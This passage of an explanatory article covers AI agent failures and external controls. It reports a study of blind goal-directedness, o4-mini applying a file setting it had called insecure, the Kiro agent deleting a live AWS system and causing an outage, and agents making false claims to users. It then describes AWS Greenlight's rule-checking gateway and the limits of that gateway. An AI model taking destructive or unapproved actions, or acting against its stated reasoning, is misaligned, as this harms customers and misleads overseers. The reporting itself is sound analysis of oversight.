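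A trial run wouldn't help much with the other two examples. The death threat and the new file permissions would both appear in the test copy exactly as planned, without breaking anything. The agent would still have to evaluate whether the result was a good idea, which it could have done without a sandbox.

Instructing agents to be careful reduced the bias somewhat. One added prompt told them to consider safety and feasibility, and another also told them to pause and reflect before each step. With the second prompt, the share of tasks showing the bias fell from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. Most of the other models improved less.

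Some agents recognized the danger and went ahead anyway. In the file-permission task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the requested setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, then applied the insecure setting. It had no false belief to correct, so checking the environment again would not have helped. A supervisor who read only its reasoning might have expected it to apply the safer setting.

These percentages are high partly because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behavior. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The smallest models showed the bias as often as the others, but their completion rates were low because they lacked the skill to finish, rather than because they were cautious.

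Human supervision is awkward here because the user supervising the agent also wrote the request. A user who believes that a certain setting will protect their files would probably say yes when the agent asks to apply it.

### The 13-hour Kiro outage

In December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live AWS system. Kiro deleted the system, causing a 13-hour outage, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve its changes. AWS made such reviews mandatory only afterwards.

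Amazon disputes much of this. It calls the interruption brief and says it affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions. The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and no customer contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon blames "user error," meaning that someone had set up access controls wrongly, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

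According to a repost of the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon also said that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected."

The newspaper also reported an earlier outage that employees linked to another Amazon tool. A senior employee called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable," because engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. In its response to the newspaper, quoted by The Stack, Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false."

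Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's account of the cause are compatible, because Kiro chose to delete the system and its permissions allowed it to. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, but that doesn't show that Kiro's decision was sound. A person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, as Amazon says, but an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a system that customers were using.

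A sandbox might not have changed that decision. Deleting a broken system and rebuilding it is often a sensible repair in a test environment, and everything would work at the end of the trial. The plan did harm because customers were without the service during the rebuild, and a test copy has no customers. Kiro would have needed a rule against taking the live system down for hours, or a person to tell it not to.

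### Less supervision and AWS Greenlight

At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS promoted agents that work with less supervision. Most companies have a person review an agent's important decisions. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users feel this review defeats the purpose of automation, because the agents are always waiting for someone.

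Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said that a lack of trust keeps customers from putting agents into production. According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, Garman illustrated this with an agent that has a 0.1% chance of error in each cycle. Over 1,000 cycles, he said, its chance of success is about 35%. The exact figure is slightly higher:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

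Like the earlier calculation for unchecked assumptions, this one treats errors as independent. It also counts every error as fatal, although agents in Amazon's study often undid their mistakes and then solved the task.

Garman's answer was AWS Greenlight, a service that checks an agent's actions against a company's rules. It uses automated reasoning, a branch of computer science that works out by mathematical logic whether a statement follows from a set of rules and facts. An ordinary test tries one case at a time, whereas a proof covers every case that the rules and facts describe. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes the process, which has four main steps:

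1. A language model drafts rules from material that the company selects, such as its procedures, its security standards and records of earlier tool calls.
2. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach resources beyond its approved access.
3. The company sees which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed rule would block, then decides whether to accept it.
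4. Software outside the harness checks every tool call and blocks those that break a rule. The agent can't use any tool or network destination that the company hasn't approved.

The second step can find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The online shop's agent might need to read customer records for one task and send emails to outside addresses for another. An agent with both permissions could send the records to a stranger. The shop could then add a rule that stops the agent from emailing outside addresses once it has opened customer records.

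AWS argues in its security blog that such controls have to be outside the agent, because a language model can't reliably enforce limits on itself. A rule that blocks the tool call works whatever the model has concluded. The blind goal-directedness results support AWS's argument. Prompts that asked agents to be careful reduced harmful actions but didn't eliminate them, and o4-mini acted against its own advice.

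### Limits of the proofs

Garman said that automated reasoning leaves no way for an agent to break a specified rule. This strong guarantee covers only the rules as written and the calls that pass through the checkpoint. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, credits AWS with documenting the assumptions candidly. The analysis assumes that tools return accurate results, so it wouldn't catch an identity check that wrongly returned "verified." It also covers only the gateway that the company names and doesn't check whether the agent can reach another.

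Dickson is more concerned about the rules themselves. Many company policies exist only in old files or in the memories of long-serving staff. He points out that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right. Bellamkonda adds that some policies are hard to word precisely. A limit on refunds is easy to enforce, while an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers needs a person to interpret it.

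Greenlight is still in preview, so its value in practice is uncertain. Its design suggests how far it could help with each of these failures, provided that the company wrote a suitable rule and every relevant action passed through the checkpoint:

| Failure | What the checks could block | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro outage | Deleting a live system without approval | A deletion that the rules allow |
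| Accidental meltdowns | Access to unapproved tools, files and websites | False reports and unsafe advice to the user |
| Blind goal-directedness | Predictable mistakes, such as making confidential files public | Permitted actions that are wrong in context |
| False belief about the shop's currency | Changes to customer records, if the agent has no permission to make them | The same changes, if it has permission |

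The checks fit the Kiro outage best, because both sides agree that the agent had too much access. They could also prevent many of the Cornell meltdowns. But about a sixth of GPT-5's medium- and high-severity behaviors in that study were false claims or unsafe instructions written to the user, which a system that checks tool calls wouldn't normally examine.

With Greenlight, people approve fewer steps but have to write and review rules. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that Garman told the consulting firms at the conference that customers "need your help" to start using such tools. Even AWS needs people to do this work well. One of its own engineers turned out to have broader permissions than anyone expected, although AWS already had IAM Access Analyzer, which uses automated reasoning to show who can reach which resources.
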